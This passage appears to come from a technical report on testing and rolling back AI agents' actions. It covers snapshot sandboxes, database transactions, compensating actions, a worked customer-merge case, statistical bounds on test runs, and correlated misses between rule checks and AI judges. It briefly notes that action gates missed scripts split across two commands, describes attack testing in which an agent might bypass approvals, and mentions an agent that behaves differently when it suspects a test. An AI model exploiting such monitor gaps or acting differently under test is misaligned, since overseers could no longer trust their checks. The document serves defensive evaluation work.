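Suppose an agent upgrades a software library, loads it in an open Python session and then decides the upgrade was a mistake. If the harness restores only the files, the old library is back on the disk but the session is still using the new one. A test that passes in that session may fail once the program is restarted. If the harness restores only the session's memory, the session returns to the old library while the files on disk are still those from after the upgrade.

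*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves and restores files and the running process together. It takes a snapshot only between actions, when no file is half written. To do this, it freezes the current layer of file changes, puts a new layer on top, and makes a frozen duplicate of the running process. To go back, it switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the duplicate. The restored process receives no command until both parts are in place.

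The duplicate initially shares its memory with the running process, so making it is quick. In the searches for code repairs that Dong and colleagues studied, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the stored files. Systems that save a whole virtual machine take much longer:

| System | Time to take a snapshot | Time to restore one |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms, while the agent waits for the model's reply | 1.9 ms, or 9.3 ms if the frozen duplicate is gone |
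| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

These differences matter most to an agent that tries many solutions and backtracks often. The test runs averaged about 26 snapshots and 28 restores each, and saving and restoring took over 40% of the total time on the two slower systems. For an agent that runs 50 commands and rarely goes back, a one-second snapshot after each command adds less than a minute, which may be a reasonable delay for being able to undo any of them.

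DeltaBox can undo changes inside a virtual machine, but for staged execution a harness would still need a way to review the result and move it to the live system. DeltaBox also can't undo changes outside the machine, such as a write to a remote database.

### Cheaper and simpler rollback

A harness can also copy the whole project folder before each risky command. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a prototype that does this and restores the copy if the command fails. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds, but the paper's timings of 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it work out to about 39%. Most of the extra time was spent copying a 250 MB folder, so the delay grows with the size of the project. At the same speed, a 10 GB folder would take more than a minute.

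The prototype's rollback rule is a more serious weakness than its speed, because it restores the copy only if the command reports an error. It recovered from all 20 failures in Yan's tests, but if a command deletes the wrong folder without an error, the prototype discards the good copy. The damaging commands in the YoloFS tests probably wouldn't have triggered a rollback either, so a person or program must check what a command did for rollback to be useful.

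Rolling back with Git is quick but can leave some damage in place. Chen and colleagues damaged a workspace in five different ways, three times each, then tried several ways to recover it. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the interrupted task could not continue in any of the 15 trials. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git doesn't fully record. Cordon recovered the workspace in all 15. Its rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds because it had done most of the work before the damage occurred.

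### Database transactions and branches

Databases offered staged execution long before AI agents existed. Inside a transaction, a statement changes real rows, but other users normally see the old values until the commit. The dry-run example becomes staged execution if the harness keeps the transaction open, has the result checked and then sends `COMMIT` instead of `ROLLBACK`. The deletion that becomes permanent is the same one the reviewer saw. Many databases also offer savepoints, which let the agent undo its latest statement without losing the earlier ones, much as it can return to a snapshot in YoloFS.

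Keeping the transaction open is a problem when a person reviews the change, because the changed rows stay locked during the review. If the agent has deleted 312 stale trial accounts and the reviewer goes to lunch, a customer returning to one of those accounts may be unable to log in, because logging in updates `last_login` in a locked row. An open transaction therefore suits an automatic check that takes a second or two. For a longer review, the harness should roll back and work from an approved list of accounts, as in the dry-run example.

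A database branch gives the team more time to check a change. It is a second version of the database that shares the original's stored data and keeps only its own changes separately, like the file layers in DeltaBox. An agent can restructure a table on the branch, commit there and let the background rules finish. The team can then study the result for a day without locking any live rows.

The live database keeps changing during that day. If a shop takes 900 orders after the agent creates the branch, the branch contains none of them, and making it the new live database would lose them all. The team can rerun the approved statements on the live database, in which case the branch has served as an isolated environment with unusually realistic data. To commit the reviewed changes themselves, the team would have to merge the changed rows into the live database and resolve every conflict where the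 live database had changed the same row.

A branch also contains real customer records and working triggers, so it needs the same precautions with personal data, credentials and outside services as any other full copy.

### Outside actions that have to wait

A queue of unsent messages gives the user time to cancel them. It works well for messages sent at the end of a task, such as an announcement that a repair is complete, because nothing the agent does later depends on a reply.

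An action in the middle of a task is harder. Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room through an outside service and put the booking number in the invitations. While the booking is in the queue, there is no number, and the agent doesn't know whether the room is free. An invented number would mislead the agent in the same way as a stub reply in a dry run. The harness has two better options:

- It can leave a labelled gap in the invitations and fill it in after the real booking. This works only if the agent's next steps would be the same whatever the service replied.
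- It can have the user approve everything so far, make the booking and start a new transaction with the real reply. The agent then works from facts, but the booking is no longer something that the harness can simply discard.

A queued action can also fail when it runs. If the agent has recorded in a file that it notified the customer, and the email provider then rejects the message, the committed file is wrong. Cordon can apply the local changes as a unit, but it has to send the outside actions separately and record whether each one succeeded.

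If the harness crashes just after sending a payment, it may have no record of whether the payment went through. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state over long periods, names duplicate side effects after a restart as a typical failure. Cordon gives each queued action a unique key so that a repeated request can be recognised. It resends an action only if there is evidence that the first attempt never completed, and otherwise leaves the case for someone to investigate.

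All this depends on the harness correctly identifying which calls reach the outside world. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that holds back irreversible actions until the commit, but claims this protection only for actions the system has classified correctly. A shell command that contacts a website without any obvious sign is easy to misclassify. Cordon therefore blocks network access for commands by default. If a tool can't provide a description of its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records it as outside its protection.

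### Why a compensating action is not an undo

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a request that has already left the system. The harness can only offset it with a further action, called a compensating action. In Yan's example, an agent rents a server from a cloud provider and then fails a later check. Restoring the local files would leave the server running, so the harness also has to ask the provider to shut it down.

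*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as one that, if it can't commit, rolls back or compensates for its effects so that no invalid ones remain. In practice, something often does remain:

| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a server | Shut it down | The bill, and anything the server did while it was running |
| Charge a customer's card | Refund the money | Several days without the money, and perhaps an overdraft fee |
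| Send an email with a wrong price | Send a correction | The recipients who acted on the first email |
| Give a contractor access to a folder | Withdraw the access | Whatever the contractor read or copied |

A compensating action is also a live action. The service may refuse it, or it may undo work that someone else has since built on the first action. The harness also has to prepare for it. To reverse a price change, for example, it needs to have recorded the old price. When an agent has taken several dependent steps, the harness should normally compensate for the last one first. If the agent started a server and then gave customers a link to it, shutting down the server before removing the link would leave them with a broken page.

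*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a framework that records the inverse of each reversible action when the agent takes it. By default, these records can use up to half of the computer's memory. When the space runs out, the framework drops the oldest records and treats those actions as committed. In a long task, the first action to become permanent may be the one all the others depend on, so a harness with such a limit should warn the user before it drops a record.

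*Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a company discovers that a supplier's price list was wrong, it can use these links to find the orders its agent placed based on that list, without searching through everything the agent has done.

### When the live data changes before the commit

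The private layer shows how the agent's changes fit the data it started from. If the live data is different by the time of the commit, the reviewed changes may no longer fit, and a commit that replaces a file can erase a correction a colleague made in the meantime.

In YoloFS, the commit installs the staged file at its path, and Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between concurrent sessions to other tools. A version check just before the commit reduces the risk of conflicts, as it does for an approved dry run, but here it must also cover files the agent only read. For example, if someone updated a price list after the agent had used it to calculate a budget, the budget would be wrong even if nobody else had changed the budget file.

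With several agents, the order of their changes also matters. Mohammadi and colleagues record what each transaction reads and changes, and they let it commit only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. Suppose agent A starts to update a stock count before agent B, but is slower. If B commits first, A's late update may overwrite B's with a figure based on old stock. Under their rule, B has to wait until A has committed or given up. However, one slow agent can delay the others, and the rule covers only work that the system records. It doesn't cover a colleague's manual edit to the stock count, so the version check just before the commit is still necessary.

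## Combining the tests in one worked case

A version check before the commit can show that the live data has changed, but not that the plan was wrong from the start. Most risky tasks need several tests, and an invented case with invented numbers shows how they fit together.

A company that sells garden tools online has bought a smaller shop and this afternoon imported its 20,000 customer records. People who bought from both shops now have two records. A manager asks an agent to merge the duplicates and email the customers affected. Staff have checked 200 of the imported records by hand and found 12 duplicates, or 6%, which suggests about 1,200 in total. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from 600 to 2,100.

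### What each test finds

The agent first matches records that share a surname and a postcode. The **dry run** lists 6,900 matches, more than three times the highest plausible number. Most of the pairs have different first names, because the rule has matched members of the same family. The agent changes the rule to require the same full name and either the same email address or phone number. The new dry run lists 1,240 matches.

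An isolated run could easily have missed this mistake, because merging a husband's record with his wife's produces no error.

The harness next runs the corrected merge in an **isolated environment**, on a masked copy of the database. For each pair, the agent moves the orders to the older record and deletes the newer one. The copy loses 3,100 invoices because a trigger deletes a customer's invoices along with the customer's record. The preview couldn't show this because it only listed the matching records. The agent changes the plan to move the invoices before deleting the newer record, and a second run on a fresh copy loses none.

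The last test is the **comparison with doing nothing**. The tester starts two fresh copies, runs the merge in one and leaves both running overnight. By morning, a scheduled job has merged 1,090 of the 1,240 pairs in the untouched copy. The job merges every pair whose names and email addresses match, moves the invoices correctly and sends no emails. The agent would therefore add only 150 merges and 1,240 emails to what would have happened anyway.

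The manager leaves the 1,090 pairs to the nightly job and limits the agent to the other 150. This removes 88% of the emails, the only part of the task that nobody can undo. The other two tests didn't show that the agent could skip the 1,090 merges, because there was nothing wrong with the merges themselves. The comparison would have missed this too if the tester had switched off scheduled jobs in the copies.

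One mistake passes all three tests. The 150 pairs include a father and son with the same name and landline. The preview lists them as a match, the merge runs without error, and the comparison counts the merge as one of the agent's 150 useful ones. A person who looked at the two dates of birth would notice the mistake. Someone can check 150 pairs in an afternoon, but few people would read 6,900 carefully.

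### The order before a risky action

| Step | Condition for passing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preview the merge | The number of matches is within the range that staff expected | The harness |
| 2. Run it in an isolated copy | Nothing changes except what the plan lists | The harness, which reports any other change to the database's owner |
| 3. Compare it with doing nothing | The extra merges are worth the emails | The manager who set the task |
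| 4. Review the exact list | Each pair is the same person | A member of the customer-data team |
| 5. Merge in a transaction | The records haven't changed since the review, and the totals match | The harness, which otherwise rolls back |
| 6. Send the emails | The merge has committed, and the first ten emails arrive with the right details | The manager |

The preview comes first because it takes seconds, and there is no point in copying the database to test a plan that matches the wrong people. The person reviews the list after the automatic tests have removed the obvious errors. The emails come last so that nobody receives a message about a merge that then fails.

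If a test leads the agent to change its plan, testing has to start again at step 1 with the new plan. Moving the invoices was a sensible correction, but it was also a new, untested write to the database. A later merge may not need every step if the possible harm is small compared with the effort of testing.

### The order before release

The company now wants the agent to handle 10,000 merges a month without a manager setting up each task. For release tests, Qi and colleagues recommend an order in which the agent's freedom and the possible harm increase together. It starts with a replay of known failures and moves through simulation, isolated runs and deliberate attacks to shadow mode, a limited release and continuous monitoring. For the customer-record agent, the stages before full release could be:

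| Stage | Condition for passing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past merges, including every known failure | No known failure returns | The developers, using an automatic check |
| Complete tasks in an isolated copy | The upper bound on the rate of harmful merges is below the company's limit | A tester who didn't build the agent |
| Attacks in an isolated copy | The agent leaks no customer data and bypasses no approval | The security team |
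| Shadow mode | Reviewers who don't know who proposed each merge rate the agent's at least as highly as the staff's | The head of customer data |
| Limited release of 50 merges a day | A daily audit finds no lost records, and staff have practised restoring the data | The database's owner, who can withdraw the agent at any time |

Qi and colleagues suggest two separate sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions by itself and one to test whether an attacker can get it past the controls. During the limited release, they would withdraw the agent automatically after a data leak, a sudden rise in rule violations or an unusual pattern of tool calls. As a rule of thumb for safety-critical work, they suggest a limit of one catastrophic event per 1,000 high-risk scenarios, with almost no tolerance for breaking hard rules. A company still has to decide what counts as catastrophic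 and whether that limit suits its work.

Passing these stages doesn't replace the tests before each risky action. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had an agent follow the published instructions for 39 skills, which are packages that teach an agent a task. Of the 144 commands the agent ran, only 2 appeared word for word in the instructions, and 50 had a type of consequence that no code in the instructions had. Someone who approved the instructions in advance would not have seen those effects. The study used a single agent, and Taneja and Weber work for a company that develops a gate for agents' actions.

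### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the tester runs 300 merges in the isolated copy and none goes wrong. The earlier 3/n rule is a shortcut for the following calculation. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

**p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%**

At 10,000 merges a month, a failure rate of 1% means about 100 wrong merges. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 300 clean runs can't rule out 100 wrong merges a month. Lowering that upper bound to one a month takes about 30,000 clean runs.

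A low error rate per merge can also add up over a long task. If each merge independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a task with 150 merges has a 78% chance of containing at least one mistake.

Each failure during the test increases the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers agents trained by trial and error, calculates how many runs are needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The tester needs 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the same method gives 299, 473 and 628 runs.

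These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the result after every run and stops when it looks good will report a bound that is too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a failure not seen in any earlier run. This bound stays valid however often the tester checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it falls below the chosen limit. The simplest form of the method still assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same source.

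The same arithmetic applies to an agent that earns more freedom through a record of approvals. Taneja and Weber point out that ten clean approvals are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Their system calculates the required number of approvals based on the risk the user will accept. For 13 of its 33 types of action, a person must always give approval, however long the record.

### Why test runs are rarely independent or representative

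The 300 runs might consist of 10 different merges, each repeated 30 times. If the agent handles a given merge the same way every time, the tester has only 10 independent results, and the upper bound is 25.9% instead of 1%. Even 300 different merges may share a cause of failure. If they all come from one import, they have the same date format, and the agent could fail on every merge from a later import that uses another format.

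*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found counts of this kind in AI developers' published evaluations. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, and a Google report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither number can be used in the formula as a count of independent runs. The paper includes at most one result per developer, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

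Representative test cases are hard to find because the company doesn't know what it will import next year. An attacker can also choose the cases the agent handles worst. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for agent risk, warns that the certificates depend on assumptions that audits don't test, including that test results carry over to real use. It adds that a certified limit can change substantially when those assumptions change.

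If staff must approve each merge before it takes effect during the limited release, the number of wrong merges that reach the database measures the agent and the staff together. To learn how the agent would do without them, the company should count each rejected merge as a failure by the agent.

### How much two tests catch together

Suppose one test catches 70% of harmful actions and another catches 80%. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of harmful actions get past both. If the weaker test also misses everything the better one misses, 20% get past both, and the weaker test adds nothing. Out of 1,000 harmful merges, the pair would let through 60 in the first case and 200 in the second.

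This multiplication is the usual argument for layers of defence, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it needs correcting if the layers don't fail independently. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how large the correction can be by testing a set of 174 fixed rules and four AI judges on 560 harmful agent actions. The rules and the judges all checked the text of each action without executing it.

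| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Together, the rules and the judge did about as well as independent tests would, but the two judges together missed nearly five times as many actions as multiplying their miss rates predicts. Using judges from different companies made no clear difference. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rules' own misses by 20%, but the added rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Improving one test may therefore not improve the combination.

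Yang's data don't prove that the rules and judges are independent, because only 7 actions got past both in the first pair. Nobody adapted the actions to evade the checks, as a real attacker would. The rules also missed 53% of a set of actions they weren't written for, so they are of limited use even if their misses are independent of the judges' misses.

The miss rate also depends on what happens to doubtful cases. One judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if sending an action to a person counts as catching it, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure is right only if someone reviews those actions and stops every harmful one.

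### Which tests share blind spots

Yang's percentages apply only to checks that read text, but his finding probably extends to other tests, because tests that use the same information or reasoning tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment, done long before AI agents, in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. The paper predicts a stronger effect if AI models from one family write, defend and test the same software.

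Some pairs of tests are especially likely to overlap:

- **The agent's explanation and a judge from the same model family.** Both may accept that two people with the same name and phone number are one customer.
- **A rule and a judge that each see one command at a time.** Neither can see harm that arises only from several commands together. Taneja and Weber's gate recognised none of three cases in which the agent downloaded a script with one command and ran it with another.
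- **Release tests and action tests in the same copy.** If the copy lacks the invoice trigger, the merge will pass both.
- **An isolated copy and a simulator based on the same documentation.** Both will lack any trigger that the documentation leaves out.

A dry run and an isolated run are a better pair, because the isolated run executes the actions that the dry run leaves out, while the dry run uses the live data. Both still miss some things, such as how customers will react to the emails. A comparison with a baseline serves a different purpose, which is to estimate what difference the agent's action makes, but it has the same gaps as the test that supplies its two results.

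Developers can measure the overlap by running every test on the same set of known harmful actions and counting those that all the tests miss. This takes more cases than most companies have. Even if two tests together catch all 50 past incidents, they could still miss about 6% of harmful actions, which is the same rate we get by multiplying the miss rates of the tests that catch 70% and 80% (30% × 20%).

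### Choosing how much a person should review

Someone still has to decide which of the agent's results a person should check. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose choosing the cheapest review policy on one set of cases and testing it on another. They tried this on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agents answered each question and stated how confident they were. The method has three steps:

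1. **Choose.** On half of the cases, find the confidence threshold that sends the fewest answers to a reviewer while keeping the combined success rate of agent and reviewer at least five percentage points above the target.
2. **Freeze.** Fix the threshold before looking at the other half.
3. **Qualify.** Apply the threshold to the other half. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its success rate reaches the target.

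The success rate is R = c × a + (1 − c) × h. Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the reviewers' success rate, which the researchers assumed to be 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 had 70.4% of its answers accepted without review, and about 84% of those were correct, so R was about 86%. The lower bound was 82.6%, above the target of 76%.

Working alone, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To qualify, Sonnet 5 needed a person to review 29.6% of its answers, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better. The exact gap in review rates is less certain than it looks, because each agent used a limited number of confidence values, so the nearest available threshold can require more review than the target does.

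Of the 16 agents tested, 15 qualified, although one did so only by having a person review every answer. The agent that failed, GLM-5.2, had an estimated success rate of 76.2%, but the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5%. Across the range of targets tested, 95% of the chosen policies qualified with the first step's five-point margin, compared with 46% without it. A threshold that only just meets the target on the cases used to choose it will often fail on new ones.

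The reviewers' 90% success rate is the weakest part of the result, because nobody reviewed the answers. GPT-5.4's policy qualifies only if reviewers succeed at least 80.5% of the time. Anthropic's testers refused a much smaller share of dangerous commands than that, though their task was different.

The company in the invented case could use this method to send doubtful merges to staff. It would have to choose the target itself, and 76% would be far too low for merging customer records. It would also have to measure how well its staff review merges and judge whether past merges resemble future ones. The basic method counts every failure equally, so a lost invoice weighs as much as a misspelled name unless the company adds a separate limit on serious harm. The agent would probably still merge the father's and son's records without staff review, because their shared name and phone number would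 make it confident.

If a company changes the threshold after seeing the results of the third step, it needs new cases to qualify the threshold again. If it changes the model, the tools or the kind of records, it also has to run the agent again.

### A checklist for deployment

Huo and colleagues published a broader checklist in August 2026, with ten questions for an organisation to answer:

- **Before deployment:** Does it record every step the agent takes? Does it know the likely failures in its own field? Has it set acceptance criteria? Has it tested the whole task in a copy that mirrors the live system? Has it decided which actions need human review, and how to roll back the rest?
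- **Early in deployment:** Does it monitor the agent's steps as well as its results? Can users report failures? Does it try to correct a run that is going wrong?
- **Later:** Does it turn past failures into lessons for the agent? Has it measured and reported how thorough its tests are?

The checklist would have prompted the garden-tool company to run the whole merge in a copy, the test that revealed the missing invoices. But it wouldn't have led anyone to the nightly job, because it has no question about what would happen without the agent.

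Huo and colleagues recommend trying to recover a failed run before rolling it back, for instance by having the agent reflect and try again. That is reasonable for a failed search, but an agent that retries after sending half of the emails may send those again. They also leave the question about thorough testing until after deployment, although the answer would be most useful before. Without an accepted standard, the organisation has to judge for itself when it has tested enough, and because the checklist contains no numbers, it also has to set its own acceptance criteria.

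### Tests for common situations

Few actions need every test in the customer-record case.

| Situation | Tests that suit it | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Staged execution with network limits, the project's own tests, and a review of the changed files | Faults that neither the tests nor the reviewer notices |
| Cloud configuration | A saved plan with a version check, and a trial in a separate account for major changes | Programs outside the plan that depend on something it replaces |
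| Database write | A preview that identifies the rows, a run in a copy with working triggers, and a transaction for the real change | Wrong records that look right, and outside programs that react after the commit |
| Payment | Checks of the payee, amount and earlier payments, card authorisation where available, and a person's approval | A convincing forged invoice, or money that nobody can recover |
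| Message to a person | A preview of the exact text and recipients, a stand-in mail server, and a small first batch | The recipient's reaction, and anything the message reveals |
| New model release | Replay, complete tasks and attacks in an isolated copy, shadow mode, and a limited release | Rare failures, new kinds of task, and an agent that behaves differently when it suspects a test |
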